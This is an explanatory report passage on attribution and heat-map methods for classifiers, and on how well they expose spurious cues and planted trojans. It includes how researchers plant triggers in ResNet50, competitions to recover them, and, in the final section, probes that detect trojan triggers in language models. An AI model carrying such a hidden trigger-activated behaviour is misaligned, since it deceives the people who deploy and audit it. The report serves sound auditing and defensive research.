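2. Enlarge the grid smoothly until it is slightly bigger than the image, and cut out an image-sized piece at a random position. This gives a mask with soft edges, whose values run from 0 (hidden) to 1 (fully visible).
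3. Multiply the image by the mask, pixel by pixel, so that the hidden areas turn black.
4. Run the network on the masked image and record its class score for the category in question.
5. Repeat this with thousands of masks, then average the scores for each pixel, giving each score a weight equal to the mask's value at that pixel.

Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another. They chose a coarse grid partly because switching individual pixels on and off can cause erratic changes in the score. A coarse grid also reduces the number of possible masks, although a 7 by 7 grid still allows about 563 trillion. The map is based on only a few thousand of these, so it contains some random noise.

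The formula for the importance of a pixel is

S(λ) ≈ (1 / (N·E[M])) Σ f(I⊙M_i)·M_i(λ)

Here, I is the image, λ is the position of a pixel, and S(λ) is that pixel's importance. N is the number of masks, and the sum runs over all of them. M_i is the i-th mask, and M_i(λ) is its value at the pixel. The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so I⊙M_i is the masked image and f(I⊙M_i) is its class score. E[M] is the expected value of a mask at a pixel, which is 0.5 when each cell has an even chance of being visible. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that, if one ignores the soft edges, a pixel's importance is the average class score over the masks that show it.

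An invented example with four cells, A to D, makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose there are six masks, each showing two cells, and the network gives these scores for "solar farm":

| Visible cells | Class score |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 |
| A and C | 0.8 |
| A and D | 0.8 |
| B and C | 0.3 |
| B and D | 0.3 |
| C and D | 0.1 |

Cell A is visible in three masks, so its importance is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.83. The same calculation gives 0.50 for B and 0.40 each for C and D. With N = 6 and E[M] = 0.5, the formula divides each cell's sum by 3. Real RISE masks do not all show the same number of cells, but the averaging works the same way.

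### What an analyst can learn from the map

The example map would show A in the strongest colour. This helps the analyst decide where to look first, because every mask that includes A scores at least 0.8 and no mask without it scores above 0.3. If A contains rows of panels, the network's answer has a plausible basis, but if A contains only a car park, she has a reason to doubt the answer.

The lower values are easy to misread. C and D each have an importance of 0.40, but the network's score is only 0.1 when just those two cells are visible. Two thirds of C's total comes from the one mask that shows it with A. An importance of 0.40 is therefore neither a 40 percent chance of a solar farm nor C's own contribution to the score, and the ranking of the cells is more informative than the values.

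Like any heat map, this one doesn't show what the network responded to inside A, which might be the panels or the fence around them. It also can't show how cells combine to affect the score, because it gives each cell only one number. Either of two cells might be enough for a high score, or a high score might require both. To find out which, an analyst would have to hide the cells separately and together.

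Comparing the heat maps for two categories can help explain why a network assigned both to the same image. Petsiuk and colleagues describe a photograph of sheep in which a network also found a cow. The map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, and they suggest that the training data may have contained few black sheep. In the satellite image, an analyst could check whether the evidence for "shopping mall" lies on the same objects as the evidence for "solar farm". If it does, those objects are probably ambiguous to the network. If the evidence for "shopping mall" lies on a large flat roof elsewhere in the image, both answers might be right.

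### Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP

The attribution method RISE only requires running the network, so an agency could use it on a contractor's product without seeing the weights. But it has to run the network thousands of times for each image.

Grad-CAM uses the inside of the network. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it for convolutional networks, which apply the same small pattern detectors across the whole image. The last convolutional layer produces a stack of small maps, each showing where the network found one learned pattern. Grad-CAM first works out how much the category's raw number, before softmax, would change if the values in each map rose slightly. It averages this effect over the map to get a weight:

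α_k = (1/Z) Σ ∂y_c / ∂A_k(i,j)

where A_k(i,j) is the value of map k at position (i,j), Z is the number of positions and y_c is the raw number for category c. It then adds up the maps, each multiplied by its weight, and sets negative totals to zero so that only evidence for the category remains.

Computing the heat map takes one run of the network and part of a backward pass, the calculation used in training to find how each value affects the output. But the heat map is coarse, with only 14 by 14 values in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe. In a picture 224 pixels wide, each value covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels. At half a metre per pixel, that square is 8 metres wide on the ground, large enough to hold several vehicles.

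Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, gives a value to every pixel. It starts from a baseline image, often a completely black one, and brightens it gradually into the real image. At each step it measures the gradient, meaning how fast the score changes with each pixel. The attribution of pixel i is

(x_i − x'_i) × ∫ ∂f(x' + α(x − x')) / ∂x_i dα, with α running from 0 to 1

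where x is the image, x' is the baseline and f is the class score.

The gradual path matters because a gradient taken only at the real image can be misleading. Suppose a score rises from 0 to 1 as a pixel brightens from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. If the pixel's brightness is 2, the gradient there is zero, although the pixel produced the whole score. Along the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. Its average is 0.5, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which matches the full score.

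The attributions always add up to f(x) − f(x'), the image's score minus the baseline's. If the baseline were a black image that scored 0.01, the attributions for the solar farm would sum to 0.62. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that this rule, called completeness, makes the size and sign of an attribution meaningful. RISE has no such rule, and the four importances in the example sum to 2.13, which does not correspond to any score.

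Completeness fixes the total attribution but not how to divide it among the pixels. Researchers have shown that several sets of reasonable-looking conditions lead to integrated gradients, which is some evidence that its division is natural. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), however, each of these proofs fixes the type of attribution and the path in advance. The user also has to choose the baseline, which can hide dark objects. Solar panels, for example, often look dark from above. With a black baseline, x_i − x'_i is close to zero for a nearly black pixel, so a panel gets almost no attribution however much the network relies on it.

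LIME, like RISE, only needs to run the network. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed explaining a single prediction with a simple model that is accurate only for inputs similar to the one being classified. LIME divides an image into patches of similar pixels, hides random sets of them, and records the network's scores. It then fits a linear model in which each visible patch adds a fixed amount to the score. Masked copies closer to the original count more in the fit, and a penalty keeps the model simple.

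A basic version of this fit, without the penalty, gives weights of 0.72 for A, 0.22 for B and 0.07 each for C and D in the four-cell example. It uses the same six scores as RISE but no longer attributes A's effect to C and D. The improvement depends on the cells' effects roughly adding up, as they do here. If the network needed two cells together, adding separate effects would misrepresent the network's behavior. LIME also relies on random samples, so two runs can give somewhat different explanations, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this kind of uncertainty.

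SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. It reveals the parts of the input one at a time, measures how much each raises the score, and averages this over every possible order. Suppose the input has two parts, A and B, and the score is 0.1 with neither visible, 0.7 with only A, 0.2 with only B, and 0.9 with both. A adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.7 if it comes second, so its attribution is 0.65. B adds 0.1 or 0.2, so its attribution is 0.15. The attributions sum to 0.8, the total change in the score, so SHAP also satisfies completeness.

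Calculating SHAP values exactly requires the model's score for every combination of visible parts. Four cells need 16 runs, but 15 patches need 32,768, so in practice SHAP estimates the averages from a sample of combinations. Faster versions exist for particular kinds of model, and some need access to the model's internals.

| Method | Access needed | What it computes | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|
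| RISE | Inputs and class scores | Average score when a pixel is visible | Thousands of runs |
| Grad-CAM | Gradients at a convolutional layer | Weighted sum of the layer's maps | One run and part of a backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients at the input, and a baseline | Each pixel's share of the change in score | One run and a full backward pass per step, often dozens of steps |
| LIME | Inputs and class scores | Weights of a simple model fitted nearby | Often about 1,000 runs, plus the fit |
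| SHAP | Inputs and class scores, in the general version | Average gain in score when a part appears | Doubles with each added part if exact, so usually sampled |

Some heat map methods can take much longer to run than others. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, timed several methods on overhead images and found that Grad-CAM took 0.12 seconds per image and LIME took 28.63 seconds. At those speeds, 10,000 flagged images would take 20 minutes with Grad-CAM and more than three days with LIME.

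### Deletion and insertion scores

Researchers often judged a heat map by whether its brightest point fell inside a box drawn by hand around the object. Petsiuk and colleagues objected that a network may recognise a car partly by the road under it, so a map that correctly highlighted the road would score poorly. They instead proposed two scores that compare the map with the network's behaviour.

To compute the deletion score, researchers remove pixels from the image, starting with those the heat map ranks as most important, and run the network after each step. They plot the class score against the fraction of pixels removed and measure the area under the curve. If the highest-ranked pixels matter to the classification, the class score drops sharply early on and the area is small. The insertion score starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the most important pixels first, so a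 good map gives a large area.

Suppose the full four-cell image scores 0.95. Removing A, B, C and D in that order might lower the score to 0.35, 0.1, 0.05 and 0, which gives an area of about 0.24. Removing them in the opposite order might lower it to 0.93, 0.9, 0.7 and 0, which gives an area of about 0.75. The map that ranks A first would therefore have the better deletion score.

Petsiuk and colleagues compared RISE with other methods on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. These are the results for ResNet50, a widely used image network:

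| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |

RISE did best on both, even against Grad-CAM, which can use the network's internals. But RISE makes its map by blacking out parts of the image, much as the deletion test does, so the test may favour it.

The main weakness of both scores is that a partly erased image is unlike the images the network was trained on. When the score falls, the erased pixels may have been evidence for the classification, or the network may be responding oddly to an image with holes in it. Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that if the restored pixels happen to form an oval on a plain background, the network may classify the image as a balloon. They therefore start the insertion test from a blurred image, which avoids sharp edges. For deletion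 they use a plain fill, because a good classifier can often work out a small blurred area from its surroundings.

RISE and LIME have the same weakness, as does SHAP when it hides parts of an image. The problem may be worse in satellite images, where a black patch can look like deep water, shadow, a dark roof or a solar panel. Klotz and colleagues show an image that a network classified as agricultural land with a score of 0.90. When they covered part of the farmland with a black rectangle, the score rose to 0.99. Taken at face value, this would mean that the hidden farmland had counted against "agricultural land". With most of the image covered, the score was still 0.38.

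The deletion test also works poorly on farmland because so much of it looks alike. In another example, Klotz and colleagues removed the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest. The class score was 0.98 with 10 percent of the pixels gone, 0.64 with half gone and 0.31 with 90 percent gone. The map would score poorly because the decline is so slow, but it may still be faithful, since the remaining fields contain plenty of evidence for the class. Deletion scores for a small solar farm and a wide plain of crops are therefore not comparable.

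### Evidence from overhead images

Klotz and colleagues tested five explanation methods to find out which suit images taken from above. They included Grad-CAM and LIME, but not RISE, SHAP or integrated gradients. They used satellite image collections from Europe, from China, and from Thailand, Indonesia and India. They also tested measures of explanation quality. A good measure should change little under slight noise in the image or the network, and change clearly when the disturbance is large enough to alter the prediction. They combined these requirements into a reliability score, with 1 as the ideal.

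A measure similar to the deletion score got 0.60. The two measures that compare a heat map with a hand-drawn outline did worst, at 0.51 and 0.52. In overhead images a category such as forest can fill the whole frame, so almost any map falls inside the outline. On the European images, Grad-CAM scored 0.43 on one of these measures, compared with 0.42 for a map of random numbers.

On the European images, the reliability of the deletion-like measure rose from 0.61 to 0.75 when it replaced areas with the average pixel value instead of black and started with the least important areas instead of the most important. An agency that wants to test heat maps on its own imagery could adopt both changes with little effort.

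Klotz and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM as a general starting point because it is fast and did well on several kinds of measure. However, it has a serious limitation for counting objects. In one scene they cite, it located only one of five aircraft. Grad-CAM gives each of the layer's maps a single weight for the whole image, which makes separate objects harder to distinguish.

Methods that obey completeness can also make a category look faint because it covers a large area. Klotz and colleagues studied an image containing farmland and a town using layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels. The network gave the two categories similar scores, but the farmland covered more ground, and its pixels received at most 0.02 each, compared with up to 0.18 for the town. On a shared colour scale the farmland would look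 faint, although the network was about as sure of it as of the town. Integrated gradients also divides a fixed total among the pixels, so with either method an analyst should not take a pale area as weak evidence.

These results are better evidence than most of the field provides. Klotz and colleagues cite a review in which only 16 of roughly 200 publications on explanations in remote sensing used a quantitative measure. Many researchers just look at the maps. *Remote Sensing Image Classification Using Deep Ensemble Learning* (2026), for example, applies Grad-CAM to overhead scenes and concludes by inspection that the network focused on the right areas, including in an image of solar panels. Inspection cannot establish that a map is faithful, and quantitative measures do not guarantee it either. Random maps beat every real method on two of the three collections when scored on one measure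 of how steady a map stays after noise is added.

Some categories also suit heat maps better than others. *What's in an Earth Embedding?* (2026) compared heat maps of different landscapes from a model that links satellite images to locations. In rainforest, the highlights tended to follow rivers and the edges of water, while those in deserts were much harder to interpret. A solar farm in open desert might therefore have a clear outline but a confusing map around it. In cities, the highlights often followed roads and waterways, but the researchers still found the maps hard to read directly, so they cut out the highlighted patches and grouped similar ones. These groups could help an analyst more than a single map, because a fence or access road that kept appearing among the patches for "solar farm" would suggest that the classifier was relying on a spurious cue.

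The evidence that a satellite image is fake may not be in any one place. An inconsistency between shadows at opposite ends of the image, for instance, would be hard to show as a bright spot on a heat map. *Deepfake Geography* (2025) applied Grad-CAM to a network trained to tell real satellite images from AI-generated ones, and found that the maps showed "limited global awareness". This could be a limitation of the network, of Grad-CAM or of both.

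A correct map of an overhead image is also hard to define. The lawn in a photograph of a dog is mostly background, but according to *Survey on Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (2026), the texture of the surroundings in a satellite image may help to identify the scene, and labels for whole scenes do not specify which areas matter. A map that highlights the ground around the panels could therefore be a mistake by the explanation method or an accurate picture of what the network used. To tell these apart, researchers need test cases in which they already know what the network relies on.

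## Experiments that test explanations against a known answer

Researchers test explanations against a known answer by building networks whose reasons for an output they already know. They might train one on x-rays in which every image of one category carries a hospital's tag, confirm that adding the tag changes the network's answer, and check whether the explanation points to the tag. They can also destroy what a network has learned and check whether the explanation changes.

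Most of these experiments use x-rays or everyday photographs, but they test the same explanation methods an agency might apply to satellite images. If a method misses a strong cue that researchers planted, an agency has little reason to expect it to find a weaker one that arose by accident.

### Scrambling the weights

Some explanation methods give reassuring results even for untrained networks. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the weights of Inception v3, an image network trained on ImageNet, with random numbers in 17 steps, from the output back to the input. After each step they made new heat maps of the same photographs and compared them with the trained network's heat maps. They repeated the test on smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and items of clothing.

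One measure was rank correlation, which is based on how closely the two maps agree when their pixels are ordered by importance. A value of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.

Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the researchers scrambled the network's weights. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that sets negative values to zero at each layer on the way back through the network. Its maps stayed the same however much of the network the researchers scrambled, so it failed the test. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, also failed.

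Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. In the map for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline was still visible after several steps of scrambling, so a person glancing at the map might well find it convincing. The rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random when the researchers took account of whether each pixel counted for or against the category, but the maps still looked alike when they ignored the sign.

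With a black baseline, dark pixels get almost no attribution whatever the network's weights are, while bright pixels nearly always get some. The map therefore traces a bright object even if the network's weights are random. A white ship on dark water would stand out even in the map of a network that had learned nothing about ships.

Heat maps can also trace edges. An edge detector is a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness, and it involves no trained network at all. Adebayo and colleagues found its pictures strikingly similar to some heat maps, and they used a very small network to show why. The network applies one 3 by 3 pattern detector at every position in a grey image, sets negative results to zero, and adds up the rest to get a score l. Away from the border, the gradient at pixel (i, j) is

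∂l/∂x(i,j) = Σ a(i+k, j+m)·w(k,m), with k and m running from −1 to 1

where w holds the detector's nine weights and a is 1 wherever the detector's result is positive and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform area, a is the same at all nine positions, so every pixel there gets the same gradient. At an edge the pattern of ones and zeros is different, and the edge shows up in the map. This happens with random weights too. The researchers suggest, cautiously, that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

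In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so a network trained on them could only memorise the labels. The network got more than 95 percent of its training images right but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the answer. The researchers thought an analyst judging by eye could mistake the maps from integrated gradients for legitimate ones.

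These tests can rule out a method for a given use, but passing them cannot show that a method's maps are faithful. A method that turned a network's weights into meaningless speckle would also pass, because new weights would produce new speckle.

Later work supports the main finding. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the scrambling with eight methods and found that every method that does not modify the gradients responded to it. For integrated gradients, the rank correlation again fell close to zero after the first step.

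*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) makes the more serious objection that the result depends on the images. If a picture contains one object, the maps of a trained network and a random one may both highlight it because there is nothing else to highlight. The researchers therefore made pictures containing two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps looked clearly different from those of a random network.

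Both results can be true, because guided backpropagation may show which of two objects matters and still fail to distinguish a trained network from a scrambled one on ordinary photographs. The 2018 result is still a good reason not to use the method to find out what a network has learned, but it does not show that the method is useless for every task.

Researchers still use the check on newer kinds of network. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to HiT, a network that divides an image into patches and is meant to show how much each patch contributes to the answer. HiT's developers ran the test themselves and found that the maps before and after scrambling had little in common, so HiT passed.

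### Cues that nobody suspects

An analyst's network is more likely to have learned something wrong, while still working well in testing, than to be random. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, built networks of the first kind. They used hand x-rays sorted by the patient's stage of growth, knee x-rays, and dog photographs sorted by breed. In each training set, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images of one category as a spurious cue. For example, they put the tag "MGH" on the hand x-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

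They then checked that the network had learned the cue by adding it to images the network had placed in other categories and counting how often the answer switched to the cue's category. They counted a network as defective if the answer switched more than 85 percent of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10 percent of the time for every cue.

Next they compared heat maps using structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and anything above 0.75 is high. These are some of the results for the hospital tag:

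| Comparison | Integrated gradients, hand x-rays | Guided backpropagation, hand x-rays | Plain gradient, dog photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective network's map of a tagged image, against a map marking only the tag | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Normal network's map of a tagged image, against a map marking only the tag | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| The two networks' maps of the same untagged image | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.42 |

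The top row is encouraging because a defective network's map highlights the tag fairly well when the user already suspects it and looks at an image that has one.

The middle row shows that all the methods also raised false alarms, highlighting the tag when the network was ignoring it. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the tag slightly better for the normal network than for the defective one. The tag's sharp edges probably explain some of this. An analyst who sees a tag highlighted therefore cannot conclude that the network relies on it.

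The bottom row represents a user who has only untagged images. With guided backpropagation, the two networks' maps looked very much alike, so she would have had no warning. With integrated gradients the maps differed, but this would have been little help, because the map could not highlight a tag that was not in the image and she would have needed a normal network for comparison.

The blurred background was even harder to detect. None of the heat map methods revealed it clearly, even when the researchers knew it was there. An agency could face a similar problem if most of its images of one category came from a satellite with slightly softer focus, because the blur would cover the whole image and wouldn't resemble any particular object.

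The researchers also tested TCAV, which measures how much a network relies on a concept that the user chooses. The user supplies example images of the concept, such as hospital tags. TCAV finds the direction in the network's internal activity that separates these examples from other images, and measures how the class score changes along that direction. It detected the tag and the stripes when someone tested for them, and raised no false alarms about normal networks. But it missed the blur, and like CAMEL in DARPA's program, it cannot test a concept that nobody has thought of.

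Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, then judged the dog classifiers. They rated whether they would recommend a network for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). People who saw only the defective network's predictions gave it a median rating of 4, whether or not the researchers had warned them about spurious cues. Among people who had been warned, the median was 3 with heat maps and 2 with TCAV, so only the TCAV group rejected the network. Among people who had not been warned, the median was 3 with every type of explanation.

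Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method worked for people who did not know what to look for. This is broadly right but slightly harsh. Without a warning, the heat map and TCAV groups rated the normal network 4 and the defective one 3, so the explanations may have made them a little more careful, though a rating of 3 would not have kept the defective network out of use.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be able to detect unknown cues after all. It also compares explanations from networks with and without the cue. A statistical comparison of many maps could well pick up a difference that a person looking at one map would miss. But the method requires a network known to be free of the cue, and an agency that had one could use that network instead.

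An analyst who suspects a particular cue can test it more directly with the researchers' check on their own networks than with any heat map. If she thinks a classifier recognises solar farms by their fences, she can paste fences into images without solar farms and count how often the answer changes. The count is imperfect because pasted images look somewhat unnatural, but it measures the network's behaviour without relying on an explanation method.

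### Planted triggers and a plain edge detector

A trojan is a hidden rule planted in a network, and its trigger is the input pattern that activates it. Researchers who plant a trojan know its trigger, so they can use it to test explanations. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in ResNet50, the ImageNet classifier that Petsiuk and colleagues had used to test RISE.

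The researchers did this by altering a small share of the training images and training the network a little longer. They used three types of trigger:

- Four were patches, or small pictures pasted into an image. With a smiley face anywhere in the picture, the network answered "bullfrog" 95.8 percent of the time.
- Four were styles that changed the look of the whole image. When the researchers gave an image the texture of elephant skin, the network answered "ice cream" every time.
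- Four were ordinary objects. The researchers found photographs that happened to contain a fork and relabelled them "cicada". The network then made this mistake in 30.8 percent of test images with a fork.

Some of the patches and styles worked only in images of one category. For instance, a green star made the network classify a wallet as an orangutan but was not supposed to affect images of anything else. The network's accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points, which a buyer without the original network might not notice.

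The researchers first tested 16 attribution methods on the patches. For each of 100 images with a patch, they measured the correlation between each method's heat map and a map of the patch's exact position. They did the same with a plain edge detector, which cannot reveal anything about a network. They tested ResNet50 and an older network, VGG19.

Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records how the score changes, consistently beat the edge detector. LIME, plain gradients, a sampled version of Shapley values and two other methods did modestly better than the edge detector on average. Integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did not beat it on average.

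RISE was not in the test. Like occlusion, it works by hiding parts of the image, so it might do well, but this would need testing. The researchers note, however, that occlusion is known to struggle with very small features, very large ones, and sets of features that work together.

The test is also somewhat strict. If the network recognised the smiley face by its eyes alone, a faithful map would highlight only the eyes and so correlate weakly with the whole patch. This could explain a mediocre score, but it hardly explains scoring no higher than a program that doesn't use the network at all.

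### Making a picture of the trigger

Even a perfect heat map would help only someone who already had an image containing the trigger. An agency that buys a classifier probably has no such image, and its test data may also lack images that would expose natural flaws. Feature synthesis avoids this problem by creating a picture from scratch that makes the network give a chosen answer.

The basic method starts with random noise. A backward pass through the network shows how each pixel affects the raw number for the chosen category. The program shifts the pixels slightly to increase that number, then repeats this many times. In symbols, it looks for the image x that maximises

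z_c(x) − λR(x)

where z_c is the raw number for category c, R is a penalty for unnatural pictures, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Without a penalty or some similar constraint, the result often looks like static to a person, however strongly the network responds to it. Some versions make only a small patch and test it in many different photographs. Others adjust the settings of an image generator instead of the pixels, so that the result looks more like a real object.

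If a smiley face causes the network to classify an image as "bullfrog", an image synthesized to produce that classification may include a smiley face, or it may just look like a frog. The synthesis program cannot distinguish a planted cause of the classification from a legitimate one, so designers usually add a term that discourages images resembling the category itself.

Casper and colleagues tested nine synthesis methods, two of which were their own. They showed the pictures these methods produced to 1,000 people in ten groups of 100, one for each method and one that saw all the pictures. For each trojan, people chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time. With the best single method, people were right 49 percent of the time on average. No method worked when the trigger was a style. The group that saw all the pictures did best, although the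 difference was not statistically significant.

Pictures made for single neurons inside the network helped less than pictures made for the output category. The researchers think this is because a network usually recognises a feature through a pattern across several neurons. This is a problem for systems like Raytheon BBN's EQUAS, which builds its sentences from individually named neurons.

Planted trojans are probably easier to find than real flaws, because training on a trigger creates an unusually strong association. SNAFUE, one of the researchers' own methods, also found flaws that nobody had planted. It makes a synthetic patch, looks for natural photographs that the network represents in a similar way, and tests whether pasting them into an image has the same effect. In a network without planted trojans, it found that adding a cat could cause an envelope to be classified as a carton.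 The network seems to have learned to associate cats with cartons from its training photographs. An analyst can act on such a finding more easily than on a heat map, because it identifies the object responsible and she can test it on new images.

### The SaTML competition and FEUD

In 2024, the researchers turned their test into a competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The network contained the same 12 trojans and four more with secret triggers. For the 12 known triggers, each team supplied ten pictures or captions, and 100 people again chose from eight options. The teams themselves had to guess the four secret triggers.

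One team set a new record on the known triggers with an improved version of the image-generator method. That team and one other identified all four secret triggers, which were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

The other successful team used words instead of pictures. Its method, TextCAVs, takes a word such as "carrot" and uses CLIP, a model trained to match text with images, to convert it into a direction in the classifier's internal activity. It then measures how sensitive a category is to that direction. To separate the trojans from ordinary associations, the team looked for words that affected the trojaned network more than a clean one. An agency could do the same only if it had a clean version of the classifier.

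Another entry, FEUD (Feature Embeddings Using Diffusion), is directly connected to intelligence work because its developers, from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, also worked on IARPA's program to detect trojans. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes FEUD's three stages. FEUD first synthesizes a rough trigger, with penalties that discourage abrupt changes between pixels and any resemblance to the target category. It then uses a model to describe the rough picture in words. Finally, it gives the picture and the description to a diffusion model, an image generator that makes a picture more realistic step by step.

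People's success in recognising FEUD's triggers varied enormously:

| Trigger | Type | FEUD's description, shortened | People who chose correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clownfish | Patch | Clownfish in the water | 92% |
| Sandwich | Object | Hamburger with lettuce and tomato | 88% |
| Fork | Object | Fork on a plate | 85% |
| Smiley face | Patch | Yellow object with a face | 82% |
| Donut | Object | Three donuts in a bag | 76% |
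| Green star | Patch | Green star-shaped object | 45% |
| Jellybeans | Style | Dog in a basket with a cake | 27% |
| Strawberry | Patch | Fruit with a bite taken out | 17% |
| Jaguar | Style | Dog standing in grass with a toy | 13% |
| Elephant skin | Style | Plate of food with a banana | 5% |
| Wood grain | Style | Birds on a tree branch | 5% |
| Apple | Object | Someone holding a blue and green object | 3% |

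FEUD's average is 45 percent, the second highest in the competition but slightly below the previous year's best. Its average for the four styles is 12.5 percent, the same as guessing. FEUD was designed mainly for patches, and most other entries also did badly on styles.

Only three of the 100 people chose correctly for the apple, while about 12 or 13 would have done so by guessing, so the picture apparently led people to a wrong answer. This kind of error can be hard to notice because the diffusion model used in the final stage produces a realistic picture whether or not the rough trigger was right.

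The jaguar result shows a different problem. That trojan made the network answer "vizsla", a breed of dog, and FEUD produced a dog, so it probably recovered the category instead of the trigger, despite the penalty meant to prevent this.

Across the two studies, at least one method helped people find each patch and object, so several tools together are more useful than one would expect from FEUD's figures. No method worked reliably on the styles. The teams had a large advantage over an agency, because they knew that the network contained trojans and which category each trigger produced. Someone checking a purchased classifier with 1,000 categories would have to make pictures for every one, then decide which odd results were trojans and which were ordinary quirks.

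### What attributions cannot guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that one large family of attribution methods has limits that no new method in the family can remove. The theorem applies to every method that is both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Experiments alone could not establish such limits, because poor results might only mean that nobody has yet invented a good enough method.

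Completeness is the summing rule described in the previous section. Linearity means, roughly, that if a model adds up a separate effect for each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own effect. The theorem also assumes that the model could be any of a fairly wide range of functions, which is easily true of neural networks. Under these conditions, using the attributions to infer how the model behaves can be no better than random guessing.

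Suppose, for example, that a network's score depends only on the brightness of one area of an image. The score is 0.1 at the baseline brightness of 0 and 0.9 at the image's actual brightness of 0.5. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the difference, 0.8. An analyst wants to know whether the score would rise or fall if the area were slightly brighter. Two networks could both match these scores, but at a brightness of 0.6 one gives 0.95 and the other gives 0.2. The attribution is 0.8 for both, so if the two networks are equally likely, she can only guess.

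The assumption about the range of models matters here because a neural network's score can change sharply between one input and the next, so the scores at two endpoints are weak evidence of what happens nearby. If the score had to follow a straight line, a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 would mean that it kept rising.

The remedy here is to run the network again with the brightness set to 0.6. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of approach in general, because once the user has said exactly what she wants to know, running the model on suitable inputs can work better than many complicated attribution methods. They apply it to finding spurious cues and to working out what change would reverse a decision.

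The theorem shows that these attributions come with no guarantee, but it does not show that they always mislead. Integrated gradients did point to the hospital tag when the user chose the right image. The theorem does not cover methods such as RISE, whose values do not add up to a score, but this is not evidence that RISE is more reliable.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, on ranking the importance of features that tend to occur together. Suppose fences and access roads appear around nearly every solar farm in the training data. One network may learn to rely mostly on the fence, and another, equally accurate, mostly on the road. A faithful ranking would put the fence first for one network and the road first for the other, but a stable ranking would be the same for both. No ranking can therefore be both faithful and stable unless it leaves the order of the fence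 and the road undecided.

This follows from the Rashomon effect. When an agency retrains a classifier as new images arrive, the explanation for the same photograph could change even if the classifier's accuracy does not, and both explanations could be correct. An analyst who compares old and new heat maps should therefore not assume that a change means a fault.

### Known triggers in language models

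Reese and colleagues also report two experiments to find known triggers in the internal activity of language models. The models turn each word or part of a word into an embedding, a list of numbers that changes from layer to layer. An active trojan should leave some sign in those numbers.

The first experiment used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on embeddings. The researchers studied 40 models, each with one or more trojans that made it produce a fixed phrase after a trigger phrase. For each trojan, they averaged the final embeddings of inputs that had set it off and, separately, those of inputs that had not. The difference between the two averages gives a direction d, and the probe scores a new embedding e by the dot product d·e. A high score means the trojan is probably active.

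At the best layer for each trojan, the probes had a mean ROC-AUC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. Choosing the best layer after seeing the results inflates these figures slightly. The average was 0.998 for trojans whose planted phrase came immediately after the trigger in training, but 0.865 for those whose phrase could appear anywhere later in the text.

As a control, the researchers also added the trigger's last word to the harmless inputs, because a probe might otherwise do well just by recognising that word. Probes on the model's initial embeddings did no better than guessing. Performance rose over the first few layers and levelled off after the fourth, which suggests that the probes were detecting something the model had computed rather than just the word.

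But training a probe requires examples of the trigger at work. An agency can use a probe to show that a model holds a sign of a known trojan, and could use it to monitor for that trojan in use, but cannot use it to find out what the trigger is or whether a new model has one.

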